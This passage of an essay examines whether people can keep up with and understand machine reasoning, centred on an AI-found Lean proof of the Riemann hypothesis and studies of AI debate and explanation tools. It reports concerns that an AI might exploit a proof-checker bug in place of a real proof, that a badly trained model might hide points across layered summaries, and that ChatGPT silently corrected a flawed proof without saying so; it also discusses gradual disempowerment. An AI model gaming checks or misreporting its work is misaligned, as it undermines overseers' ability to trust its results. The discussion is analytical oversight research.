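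Two smaller projects have made displays for the much longer traces of reasoning models. *ReTrace* (2025) divides a trace into phases, such as breaking the problem down and evaluating possible answers. Its 18 test users understood traces better with the display and felt it took less work than reading the raw text. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes ReasonDiag, which checks each step for factual and logical errors and shows in a diagram how an error spreads to later steps. In interviews, 16 users found it helpful.

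A clear display of a model's reasoning trace may still mislead people about how the model works. In Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg's *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read traces for easy maths problems. For each marked sentence, they chose which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. The researchers had found the answer by removing each earlier sentence in turn and letting the model continue. People were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

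In one trace, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on an earlier remark, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and not on the sentence that stated the distance. Without the remark, the model wrote something else. This is good evidence that people can't see what leads the model to write a particular sentence. But a sentence can change without changing the argument, so people may understand the mathematics in a trace better than a score of 29% suggests.

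### Debates between AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each debater is meant to point out flaws the person would have missed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with claims about little-known developments in science and technology. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The share of judges who chose the true claim rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. The share fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, when judges had a single AI adviser, which argued for the true claim in some sessions and the false one in others.

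Debate clearly did better than the single adviser, but judges still chose the wrong claim more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned to a related claim, which is close to comprehension as defined here. The share who were right rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase could easily be due to chance.

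*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar advantage for debate on claims about COVID-19. However, Jain and colleagues found that two opposing fact-checks neither helped nor harmed people, and that people did better with plain evidence. Debate may be most useful when people start with a mistaken belief and have no good way to look up the facts.

### When readers can't check the whole explanation

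Unlike place notation, AI explainers improve while people use them. This is the best reason to think that they could keep helping people as machine reasoning gets longer and harder. But a better explainer can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier study in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate, because the advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four methods of supervising AI, including debate, all of which failed more often as the supervised system became stronger.

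Instead of checking every step of an argument, people can check a few at random, as an auditor does. This works well when errors are common, but it can easily miss a rare error, and one wrong step can ruin a proof. If 100 of an argument's 1,000 steps are wrong, checking 50 random steps will reveal at least one error more than 99% of the time. If only one step is wrong, 50 checks will find it 5% of the time.

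Computer scientists have designed exchanges, called interactive proofs, in which a few checks can make someone almost certain that a claim is true. Suppose a man tells a colour-blind friend that her two socks are different colours. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the socks were the same colour, he could only guess, and would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. Repeated correct answers therefore let her verify his claim without comprehending the difference, which she still cannot see.

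*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the idea to a person questioning a stronger language model. It acknowledges that people may misjudge a check even when told to make it, and that an honest model may fail to answer a fair question. People also have to make the checks, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people look at the evidence behind an AI's answer, even when the answer links to it.

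Formal verification with a program like Lean avoids these problems where it is available. But Lean checks only the formal proof, not the accompanying explanation in ordinary language. An AI system could write a correct proof and a wrong explanation of why it works, and a reader who trusted the explanation would believe a true theorem for a bad reason. Readers can catch some of these mistakes by testing a prediction based on the explanation. For example, if the theorem depends on a certain assumption according to the explanation, they can ask for a counterexample without that assumption and have a computer check it.

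## A case: the machine-found proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the work to make it readable

In November 2026, mathematicians got a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in their subject, but no explanation of the proof in ordinary language. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + … for any s greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other complex numbers. The hypothesis is that all of these other zeros have a real part of ½.

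The zeta function is connected with prime numbers because its sum can also be written as a product with one factor for each prime. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the usual estimate is about 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000.

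On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original to a family of related functions. The release was about 17.5 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Only one file contained comments, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

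### What the checks established

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who writes the blog Xena, had set out four questions to ask about any proof in Lean. They appear in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four:

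1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem people have in mind? Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a similar one? Two independent programs compared them and found that they matched.
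4. Could the proof exploit a bug in Lean? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains why running several checkers, which had worked well for years, no longer seemed enough in 2026. AI models had become good at finding bugs in checkers, and some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had not seen one do this unprompted, but he wrote a checker, con-leche, with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 definitions, theorems and other declarations in the Riemann hypothesis proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

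This is about as strong as verification gets. Verification was also easier here because the statement of the hypothesis takes only a couple of lines in Lean. By comparison, the company Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the part that defines the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

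The checks leave no reasonable doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true. But nobody can learn from them why it is true, or whether the same method would solve a related problem. The communities end their statement by saying they look forward to the work of explaining the proof's new ideas.

### From 17.5 million lines to 478,000

Volunteers first tried to remove what the proof didn't need. According to Jay, one project deleted everything the final theorem never used, but this reduced the total by at most about 8%, and the result never compiled. Dehaye (2026) reports in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* that the Lean community's own repository cut the total by about a fifth.

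On 25 November, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released two much shorter versions. He made them with colleagues and Claude, which wrote all the code and documentation.

| Version | All lines | Lines of code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17,507,967 | not given |
| After community trimming | 13,737,791 | not given |
| Sernau's readable edition | 477,927 | about 300,000 |
| Sernau's compact edition | about 113,000 | about 76,000 |

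The original has about 37 times as many total lines as the readable edition and about 155 times as many as the compact edition. News reports implied a ratio of about 230 for the compact edition because they compared all the lines of the original with only the lines of code in the compact edition.

In a brief account that Jay quotes, Sernau says he unrolled the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for places to simplify it, and then rolled the definitions up again. Unrolling the definitions makes the proof longer, but it also brings together steps that were in different files. Suppose one file doubles a quantity to fit a general lemma, and another file later halves the result. Someone who tidies one file at a time will find nothing to remove from either, but in the flat version the two steps are close together and cancel out.

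Some parts needed new mathematics. For example, Sernau replaced the part of the proof related to Vandiver's conjecture, a separate problem in number theory, with a different argument.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the compact edition proves exactly the same five statements as the original, and that six checkers accepted it. Compiling the original to check it took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, while the compact edition takes an hour or two on an ordinary 12-core computer.

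Most of the original's length was therefore not essential to the proof. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to understand it, but even the readable edition is about a fifth as long as mathlib. Jay estimates from the original's ratio of lines to pages that the compact edition would fill fewer than 1,300 pages. The estimate is probably too low, because each line of a compact proof is likely to need more explanation.

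Sernau's two editions also show that the shortest version needn't be the easiest to read. The edition meant for people is about four times as long as the one meant to be short, with more documentation and a clearer structure, including navigation guides. When the editions came out, no mathematician had read the whole proof.

Progress then slowed. By the morning of 27 November, volunteers had merged more than 2,000 further changes into the readable edition, but it was still about 480,000 lines long, and the number of declarations that the final theorem depends on had fallen by only 1.5%. Dehaye, a mathematician who used to work on the zeta function, thinks small changes no longer help and that further progress needs a larger new idea. He may be right, but two days is a short time to judge by, and the volunteers may have been making the text clearer instead of shorter.

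### Maps and guides

Other people tried to explain the proof without rewriting it. The most useful overview for a mathematically trained reader is probably an illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). It divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the Lean code.

The atlas starts with a weighted count of primes and their powers:

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

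The sum covers the whole numbers n up to y. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. If y is 10, the sum is 9.114 and G(10) is 1.861. Subtracting log 2π (1.838) from G(10) and dividing by √10 gives 0.007. If the hypothesis is true, this figure stays between about −0.046 and 0.046, however large y is. But if the zeta function had a zero with a real part of 0.8, the figure's swings would grow about eightfold each time y became a thousand times larger.

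The proof uses this connection in three stages:

1. Arithmetic shows that certain combinations of sums like G(y) never rise much above √y anywhere in a long range, such as from 10,000 to 1,000,000. Such ranges exist as far out as one likes.
2. Analysis shows that a zero with a real part greater than ½ would break this ceiling, so there are none.
3. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, so a zero with a real part of 0.3 would have a partner at 0.7. Since there are none to the right of ½, there are none to the left either.

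Someone who follows this outline can predict, for example, that if the arithmetic had given a ceiling of about y^0.6 instead of √y, the same reasoning should have ruled out only zeros with a real part above 0.6. Being able to predict this shows some understanding of how the parts fit together.

The outline doesn't explain why the ceiling holds, which is the hard part. The proof derives the ceiling from a chain of about √x theta lifts, where x is the size of the numbers involved, so for numbers around a million the chain has about a thousand lifts. Each lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another. The atlas names this step and shows where it is in the code, but it maps only 107 declarations, about one for every 14,000 that con-leche checked.

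In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador maps the fields of mathematics that the proof uses. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, had Claude help him sort about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields and assign each file of the proof to one of those fields. The proof's steps cover 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps join different fields. Both figures are higher than for the other four proofs he mapped, which include Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

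This map shows why no single specialist finds the proof easy. It doesn't show what any step does, and its figures are rough. Zador's program assigned each file to a field based on the file's name and the names of the results in it. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is a separate display that draws every file as a rectangle. It used a different method to label fields, and its labels agreed with a language model's reading only about half the time. Alpöge's code also had to build many theories that mathlib lacked, so some of the variety of fields may reflect gaps in the library.

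Readers who mainly want to know what the hypothesis means can use *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), an interactive site that Claude Fable 5.2 made for Casey Dunn of Yale. It shows a point moving up a vertical line of inputs while the output of the zeta function loops around and repeatedly passes through zero. This makes the hypothesis much easier to picture, but a reader can picture every zero on the line without knowing why they all lie there.

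Rubinstein's guide is the most detailed of these accounts and had reached 265 pages two days after the release. He wrote it in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from Claude and two other AI tools, and covered only the original zeta function. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes and two other estimates. It proves those two estimates from published theorems and reduces the upper bound to 13 numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. It also works through the simplest case of the construction in full.

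A number theorist can therefore read the last part of the argument as a normal proof and see which 13 claims still need explaining. To find out why those claims are true, they have to read the Lean code.

### What people could explain by December

That gap was still open in early December. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on 2 December, gives a shorter derivation that builds on the work of Sernau and Rubinstein. Holtz shows that it is enough to examine a sum over certain primes at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, because any zero to the right of the line would still be detectable there. But her paper also does not derive the arithmetic bound that the argument needs.

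People had found short, readable explanations of how the hypothesis follows from the bound, but the full proof of the bound existed only in Lean. A mathematician who had read everything could describe the strategy and reuse the analytical part, but would have to trust a computer on the arithmetic.

Experts made faster progress with a related result a few weeks earlier. On 6 October, OpenAI announced 377 AI-generated results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Under this weaker hypothesis, the zeros lie at least some fixed distance to the left of the line where the real part is 1, but not necessarily all on the line where it is ½. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from the weaker one.

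Within two weeks, Quanta Magazine reported that human experts had made sense of the proof. Alexander Dunn, another number theorist, described it as a surprising combination of well-known ideas. It relied partly on techniques that he and Radziwiłł had pioneered, and both were among those working to understand it.

Mathematicians had had the proof of the full hypothesis for about as long when Holtz's paper appeared, so time alone doesn't explain the difference. The October results came as papers, while Alpöge released only code. The earlier proof also suited people who already knew its main techniques. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the proof of the full hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

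### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

A readable account helps people understand a proof only if the argument it describes works, and a check in Lean may not guarantee that. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a small example, the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1); at x = 0 the expression is 1, but the wrong version gives −1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation without saying so, and Lean accepted the result, although the original argument was wrong.

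Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The written proof needs bounds on four extra derivatives of one function to control another, while the Lean proof needs five. A bound involving pressure also differs between the two versions, as does the argument for it.

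They don't claim the written proof is wrong. Needing five derivatives instead of four may make no difference to the final theorem, which the Lean code proves either way. But the check gives readers no assurance about the steps where the paper and the code differ. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every possible ambiguity in mathematical writing, but this doesn't mean that matching one particular paper to its Lean code is impossible.

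Buzzard reports that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code have code that doesn't cover the main theorem at all. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it did.

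The problem did not arise at first for the Riemann proof because, as Torres observes, there was no written proof for the code to disagree with. Each new guide brings the problem back, since it can disagree with the code. The atlas reduces this risk by linking its steps to specific lines of Lean, so a reader who doubts a step can check it against the code.

### Tao's five stages

Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had anticipated a proof like this. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay written three months before Alpöge's release, divides the solving of a problem into five stages. The Riemann proof had got about halfway through them by early December:

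1. Someone generates a proof. Alpöge and Claude did this.
2. Someone verifies it. The Lean community finished this in a day.
3. Someone explains it clearly. The guides had done this for the strategy, but not for the arithmetic.
4. Other mathematicians digest and accept it, which includes using it in their own work. This had barely started.
5. The field absorbs it into its standard theory and textbooks, usually with a better proof than the first one. This often takes many years.

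Tao expects AI to speed up the first two stages much more than the last two, so that proofs pile up in between. He calls this "proof indigestion". He wants mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for "proof digestion", his name for explaining, refereeing and absorbing proofs.

AI largely wrote the readable edition, and Tao thinks it will get better at writing clear explanations, but he warns that a text can also be too polished. When people write up a proof, they usually leave traces of the parts they found hard, such as an unusually careful lemma, an apology or a change of notation. Readers can use these traces to see where to slow down. An AI system may remove them and make hard steps look as easy as routine ones, leaving a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from."

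His evidence is mostly his own experience. As a young man he struggled through Jean Bourgain's papers and covered one in frustrated notes, but came to understand how Bourgain thought. Many other readers may have given up. The idea fits with the "illusion of understanding" that psychologists suspect animations can create. Researchers could test it by giving one group of mathematicians a proof with the traces of difficulty and another group the same proof without them, then asking both to adapt it to a new problem.

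Tao also proposes that researchers shouldn't publish a result if they can't give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. Under this rule, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still incomplete in December, although it had been verified on 21 November.

### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and question whether such a text should count as a proof. They argue that for most of history a proof has been something mathematicians can grasp and share, which in principle lets people see for themselves that a theorem is true. Mathematicians have treated formal proofs as an ideal because they make every step explicit, but De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-generated ones should make mathematicians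 reconsider what they want from a proof.

One reply is that people can check the Riemann proof for themselves too. Anyone with a suitable computer can download it and run several checkers on it, including one whose author has proved it sound. They still have to trust the computer and the people who wrote the checkers' specifications. But readers of a long human proof also usually trust colleagues for the parts outside their own field, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge.

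Intelligibility also depends on the reader and changes over time. If a text must be intelligible to count as a proof, Alpöge's code might gradually become one as people learn to read it, even if the code stays the same. It seems simpler to say that he released a proof in November and that mathematicians have been working to understand it since.

Most mathematicians seem likely to talk about it that way. Torres reports that the science writer Konstantin Kakaes predicted on the day of the release that they would probably accept a verified proof before anyone understood it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson regarded a Lean certificate as the strongest check available, but said that mathematicians would not be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean and that distilling the ideas would take years. De Toffoli and Duede complain that those ideas are missing. They hold that a proof should give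 people insight and that the AI-generated ones have not done so.

Another event on 20 November shows why mathematicians want the certificate as well. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same generalised hypothesis, written without AI in ordinary mathematical language. Another expert, Brian Conrad, had already spent months studying it. Yet within about eight hours, Torres recounts, readers with AI models had written to Vakil about problems in the draft, and he added a note saying so.

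## The argument over whether tools can keep pace with machine reasoning

Mathematicians may well understand the Riemann proof within a few years, but by then AI systems will probably have produced many more proofs of that size. A pessimist can turn this worry into an argument with three premises:

1. People can take in only a limited amount of information per second.
2. Tools multiply what people can follow by some fixed factor.
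3. The amount of machine reasoning keeps doubling.

If all of these are true, people will fall behind sooner or later, and better tools will only change the date.

### How much people can take in

The best-known estimate of how fast people process information is about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,024 possibilities. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, get this figure from typing, among other things. A very fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister did a similar calculation for a man who inspected a scrambled Rubik's Cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded.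 A cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 12 bits a second.

The rate at which people take in information varies with the activity. Zheng and Meister give about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits and 28 to 45 for reading English, which is closer to what people do when they follow an argument. But even at four times the usual estimate of 10 bits a second, human intake is tiny. At 10 bits a second, someone who never slept would take in less than 4 gigabytes in 100 years. People can't make up for this by following many arguments at once, since even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time.

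The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a much higher rate. But he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Following an argument is a conscious task, so his objection gives little support to the view that tools can keep pace with machine reasoning.

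Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the bits-per-second estimate counts how many choices a person makes or recognises, and that a few words can call up a large body of knowledge that the speaker and listener share. Whether a bridge is open is at most one bit, but a driver who knows the city can use it to replan a dozen journeys. So a limit on bits per second doesn't limit how much someone can understand from each bit. However, the driver first had to learn the city at the usual human speed.

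Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink exists to give people a faster connection to computers. Zheng and Meister predict that even with that connection he would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, a rate a telephone can already handle. Jiang expects implants to bring real benefits to people who have trouble moving or speaking, but smaller and smaller gains beyond that, because the user still has to form and confirm each thought. These are predictions, and Jiang accepts that nobody knows how fast thoughts run before people express them. Still, the premise that people can take in information only at a limited rate seems safe for now.

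### How long a better tool would last

Suppose people can just keep up with machine reasoning today, and a new tool lets them follow 200 times as much, which is somewhat more than the factor by which Sernau's compact edition shortened the Riemann code. They will fall behind once machine output has grown 200-fold, which takes about 7.6 doublings. If output doubles every six months, that will happen in about 3.8 years.

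Six months is only an assumption. Nobody has a good measure of how much reasoning machines produce, and lines of code or pages of text are poor measures because so much of them can be repetition. For comparison, Zheng and Meister assume that computing power doubles every two years. The table shows how many years a tool would last at different rates:

| Gain from the tool | Output doubles every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
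|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 200-fold | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 5.0 | 10.0 | 19.9 | 39.9 |

The first row is about the benefit people got from a diagram of the pulley problem. If machine output doubles every six months, a tool with a millionfold gain keeps pace only about six years longer than one with a 200-fold gain, even though it is 5,000 times as good.

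Sharing the work among more people has the same limitation. If all eight billion people on Earth each followed a different part of the reasoning, they could keep up for about 33 doublings, or 16 years, longer than one person could, but nobody would comprehend the whole.

These results depend on output doubling repeatedly. If it instead grew by the same amount every year, reaching twice this year's level next year and three times the year after, a 200-fold gain would last 199 years.

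### The part people have to do themselves

Suppose it takes 100 hours to understand a proof. A tool can help with 90 of them by finding earlier results, checking calculations and drawing diagrams, but the reader has to spend the other 10 thinking. If the tool makes its part of the work ten times faster, the total falls to 19 hours, so the reader finishes about 5.3 times as fast. If it makes that part 100 times faster, the total is 10.9 hours, and however fast the tool gets, the total can't fall below 10.

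If a tenth of the work must be done by people, no tool can speed up the whole more than tenfold. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 made the same point about computers with many processors. If machine output doubled every six months, a tenfold gain would keep up with it for only 1.7 years. If the human share were a hundredth, the limit would be 100-fold, enough to keep up for 3.3 years.

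The real share surely varies from one proof to another. In *Even more on AI and math*, a computer scientist describes a case in which it was large. A colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to get a solution in about an hour to a problem that had been public since 2015. The proof ran to more than seven pages and seemed correct. But the computer scientist, a specialist in the area, couldn't see the idea behind it or keep all its notation in mind, and decided it would be easier to prove the result from scratch. The new proof was two pages long and established something slightly stronger, but it took so long to find that the computer scientist fell behind on other work.

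This example partly supports the pessimist, since a person needed much longer to understand the result than the machine needed to prove it. But the next reader has only two pages to read, which shows that a better explanation can reduce the hours of thinking a reader has to do. Someone still has to find that explanation, and the computer scientist doubts that this one could have been found without years of earlier work on related problems. A student who can get an answer by waiting an hour may never do that work.

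### Gains that grow with the material

The premise that tools give only a fixed gain is the weakest of the three, because definitions and lemmas can shorten a text by much more than any fixed factor. Scientific theories can do something similar. Astronomers predicted the positions of the planets quite accurately for a thousand years with Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles. In The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, Zador, the neuroscientist who mapped the fields used in the Riemann proof, says that Newton's theory was barely more accurate, but its single law covered every orbit, as well as falling apples and the tides. Someone who has learned the law can use it for ten orbits or ten million, so the gain grows with the number of orbits.

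Zador argues that people understand a theory when it is small enough for them to run in their heads. An AI system can hold far more than a person, so it has less need to compress what it learns. His main evidence is an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a model on tens of millions of simulated orbits. The model predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to work out the gravitational forces, its answers made no sense and implied different laws of gravity for different parts of the data.

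This is good evidence that a system can predict well without containing a short theory that people could learn from it, even when such a theory exists. It is weaker evidence about today's language models, which were trained on physics textbooks and can explain Newton's law. The mathematician David Bessis has a related complaint about AI-written proofs in Lean. According to a LessWrong post on *The fall of the theorem economy*, he thinks these proofs lack useful abstractions and that the intuitions people gain from proving a theorem matter more than the proof.

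A pessimist can also reply that some machine discoveries may have no short explanation, just as most long strings of symbols have no short description. Even if every result has a short explanation, there may be too many to learn. A mathematician who spends 2,000 hours a year learning new ideas that take 20 hours each can learn 100 a year. If machines come up with 100 worthwhile ideas this year and the number doubles every six months, they will come up with 400 next year and 1,600 the year after. Abstraction therefore lets people keep up only if new ideas accumulate much more slowly than new results. The Riemann proof is slightly encouraging because, Zador writes, it needed no new kind of mathematics as far as mathematicians can tell.

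### Understanding only what matters

People don't need to understand everything that machines produce. A patient deciding whether to have an operation needs to know the likely benefits, the risks and the alternatives, and learning these doesn't take twice as long whenever the amount of medical research doubles. If the amount people need to understand for each decision stays the same, machine output can grow indefinitely without making that decision harder to understand.

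Brains already select a tiny fraction of the information that the senses take in. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light receptors in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, of which a typist's brain picks out the 10 it needs. They therefore suggest that many blind people would be better off with a device that describes the important things in front of them than with an implant that sends raw images to the eye. But the device has to select what to describe, and its user can't easily tell whether it has left out, for example, a cyclist coming out of a driveway.

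Readers of a summary of machine reasoning have the same problem. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe what mathematicians want to know about a proof besides whether it is correct: which parts do the "heavy lifting", which are new or surprising, and which are routine. Knowing this helps them judge whether the argument would work elsewhere. Such an account could save a reader most of the 100 hours. But whoever writes it has to understand the proof, and a reader who wants to be sure that a step is routine may have to read that step.

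If AI systems write these accounts, the accounts may improve along with the reasoning they explain, which would increase the gain over time. Suppose a tool starts with a 200-fold gain that doubles every year, while machine output doubles every six months. The tool would keep pace for 7.6 years, compared with 3.8 years if the gain stayed fixed. If the gain also doubled every six months, people would never fall behind by this measure.

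However, people still read at the same speed, so each page they read has to stand for more and more reasoning. A page that replaces 200 pages of reasoning today would have to replace about 200,000 after the amount of reasoning doubles ten more times. Readers understand only the page they read and have to take the rest on trust.

That trust may sometimes be reasonable. If AI systems summarise one another's summaries, each a tenth as long as the one before, six layers shorten the text a millionfold. An important point with a 99% chance of getting through each layer correctly has a 94% chance of getting through all six. But this calculation assumes that mistakes are random. Models trained in similar ways may get the same difficult points wrong, and a model whose bad training led it to hide something could leave it out of every layer. People can test a summary by checking parts of it or making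 predictions from it, but only on the points that occur to them.

### What keeping pace could mean

The argument can end in three ways, which people on both sides sometimes run together:

- People keep pace everywhere if somebody soon comprehends every important result that machines produce. The human effort per result would have to fall as fast as the number of results grew.
- They keep pace on selected matters if they comprehend what bears on their own decisions and leave most of the rest unread. They would need a reliable way to select, and the decisions themselves couldn't multiply as fast as machine output.
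- Tools only delay the gap if people eventually fall behind even on the matters they most need to understand.

The physicist David Deutsch is the best-known defender of the view that people can understand anything that can be explained. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, much as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He also thinks that an AI would be a universal explainer, as people are, which suggests that people could eventually grasp any idea it had.

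A commenter on the same post objects that as a small child he could have learned to carry out every basic operation of a computer, but would have had no idea why he was doing any of it. Deutsch could reply that the child can learn the missing ideas later. When the interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Deutsch about people who seem unable to learn difficult subjects, he attributed some cases to brain damage, but said that a difficulty affecting 24% of the population must lie in people's "software", not their hardware. This claim is hard to test, because anyone who fails to learn something might have succeeded with better teaching.

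Deutsch's claim, even if correct, is only about what people can understand given enough time. Someone who read ten pages an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need twelve and a half years to read 250,000 pages of the written Riemann proof. So people might be able to understand everything in principle and still fall further behind machines every year.

Zador's requirement that a theory fit in a person's head may be less strict than it sounds, and closer to Deutsch's view, if only the theory's outline has to fit. One of Zador's examples of a theory that fits is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's account of how a nerve cell fires, which has four variables. Hardly anyone could solve its equations mentally. But people can remember that sodium flows in quickly and potassium flows out slowly, use that to reason about what would happen if one of the flows changed, and leave the calculations to a computer.

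Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes a thought experiment by the mathematician Daniel Litt in which people never catch up with AI. Superintelligent AI systems have filled a library with every possible proof, so visiting mathematicians could never add a new one. Litt thinks they would be thrilled and start reading at once, because "the job now is to try to understand things."

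This is a good answer to the fear that mathematicians would have nothing left to do, but it doesn't show that they would keep pace everywhere, since they could understand at most the parts of the library they chose to study. Real AI output is also messier than Litt's library. In March 2026, Litt said that AI models had solved perhaps eight of ten research problems in a recent test, but had also written thousands of pages of garbage. Lean can now filter out incorrect proofs if someone has put them into code, but it can't identify which of the correct ones are worth reading.

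### What people would lose by not following

A mathematician who leaves some work unread misses some good mathematics, but the consequences could be more serious if people stopped following their economies, laws and governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of these without any AI system seizing power, simply because AI gradually replaced human work and judgement.

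Kulveit and colleagues fear, among other things, a loss of comprehension. Financial markets could become too fast and complicated for anyone to regulate sensibly. Citizens might need AI to understand laws that AI had written, and officials might need still more AI to review an AI system's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the worst case to cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the systems they depend on.

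Some expect competition to push people out of decisions even where tools could help them follow the machines' reasoning. For example, a company that keeps a tenth of its work for people can become at most ten times faster, while a competitor that drops this rule has no such limit. The pressure is therefore strongest on the work in which people do their own thinking.

Kulveit and colleagues propose, among other remedies, requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable to people, so that people can still navigate law, institutions and science on their own. They also propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with the competition. A delegate would help people who can't follow what is going on, but they would have to trust it. They also want to limit how much AI systems may decide, but admit that such limits would sacrifice some of AI's benefits,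 tempt companies to evade them, and probably serve mostly as stopgaps.

Their case rests on reasoning and historical comparisons, such as with states that live on oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises them and others for assuming that AI would improve without interruption while people lost their influence. If progress stalled, people would have more time to catch up.

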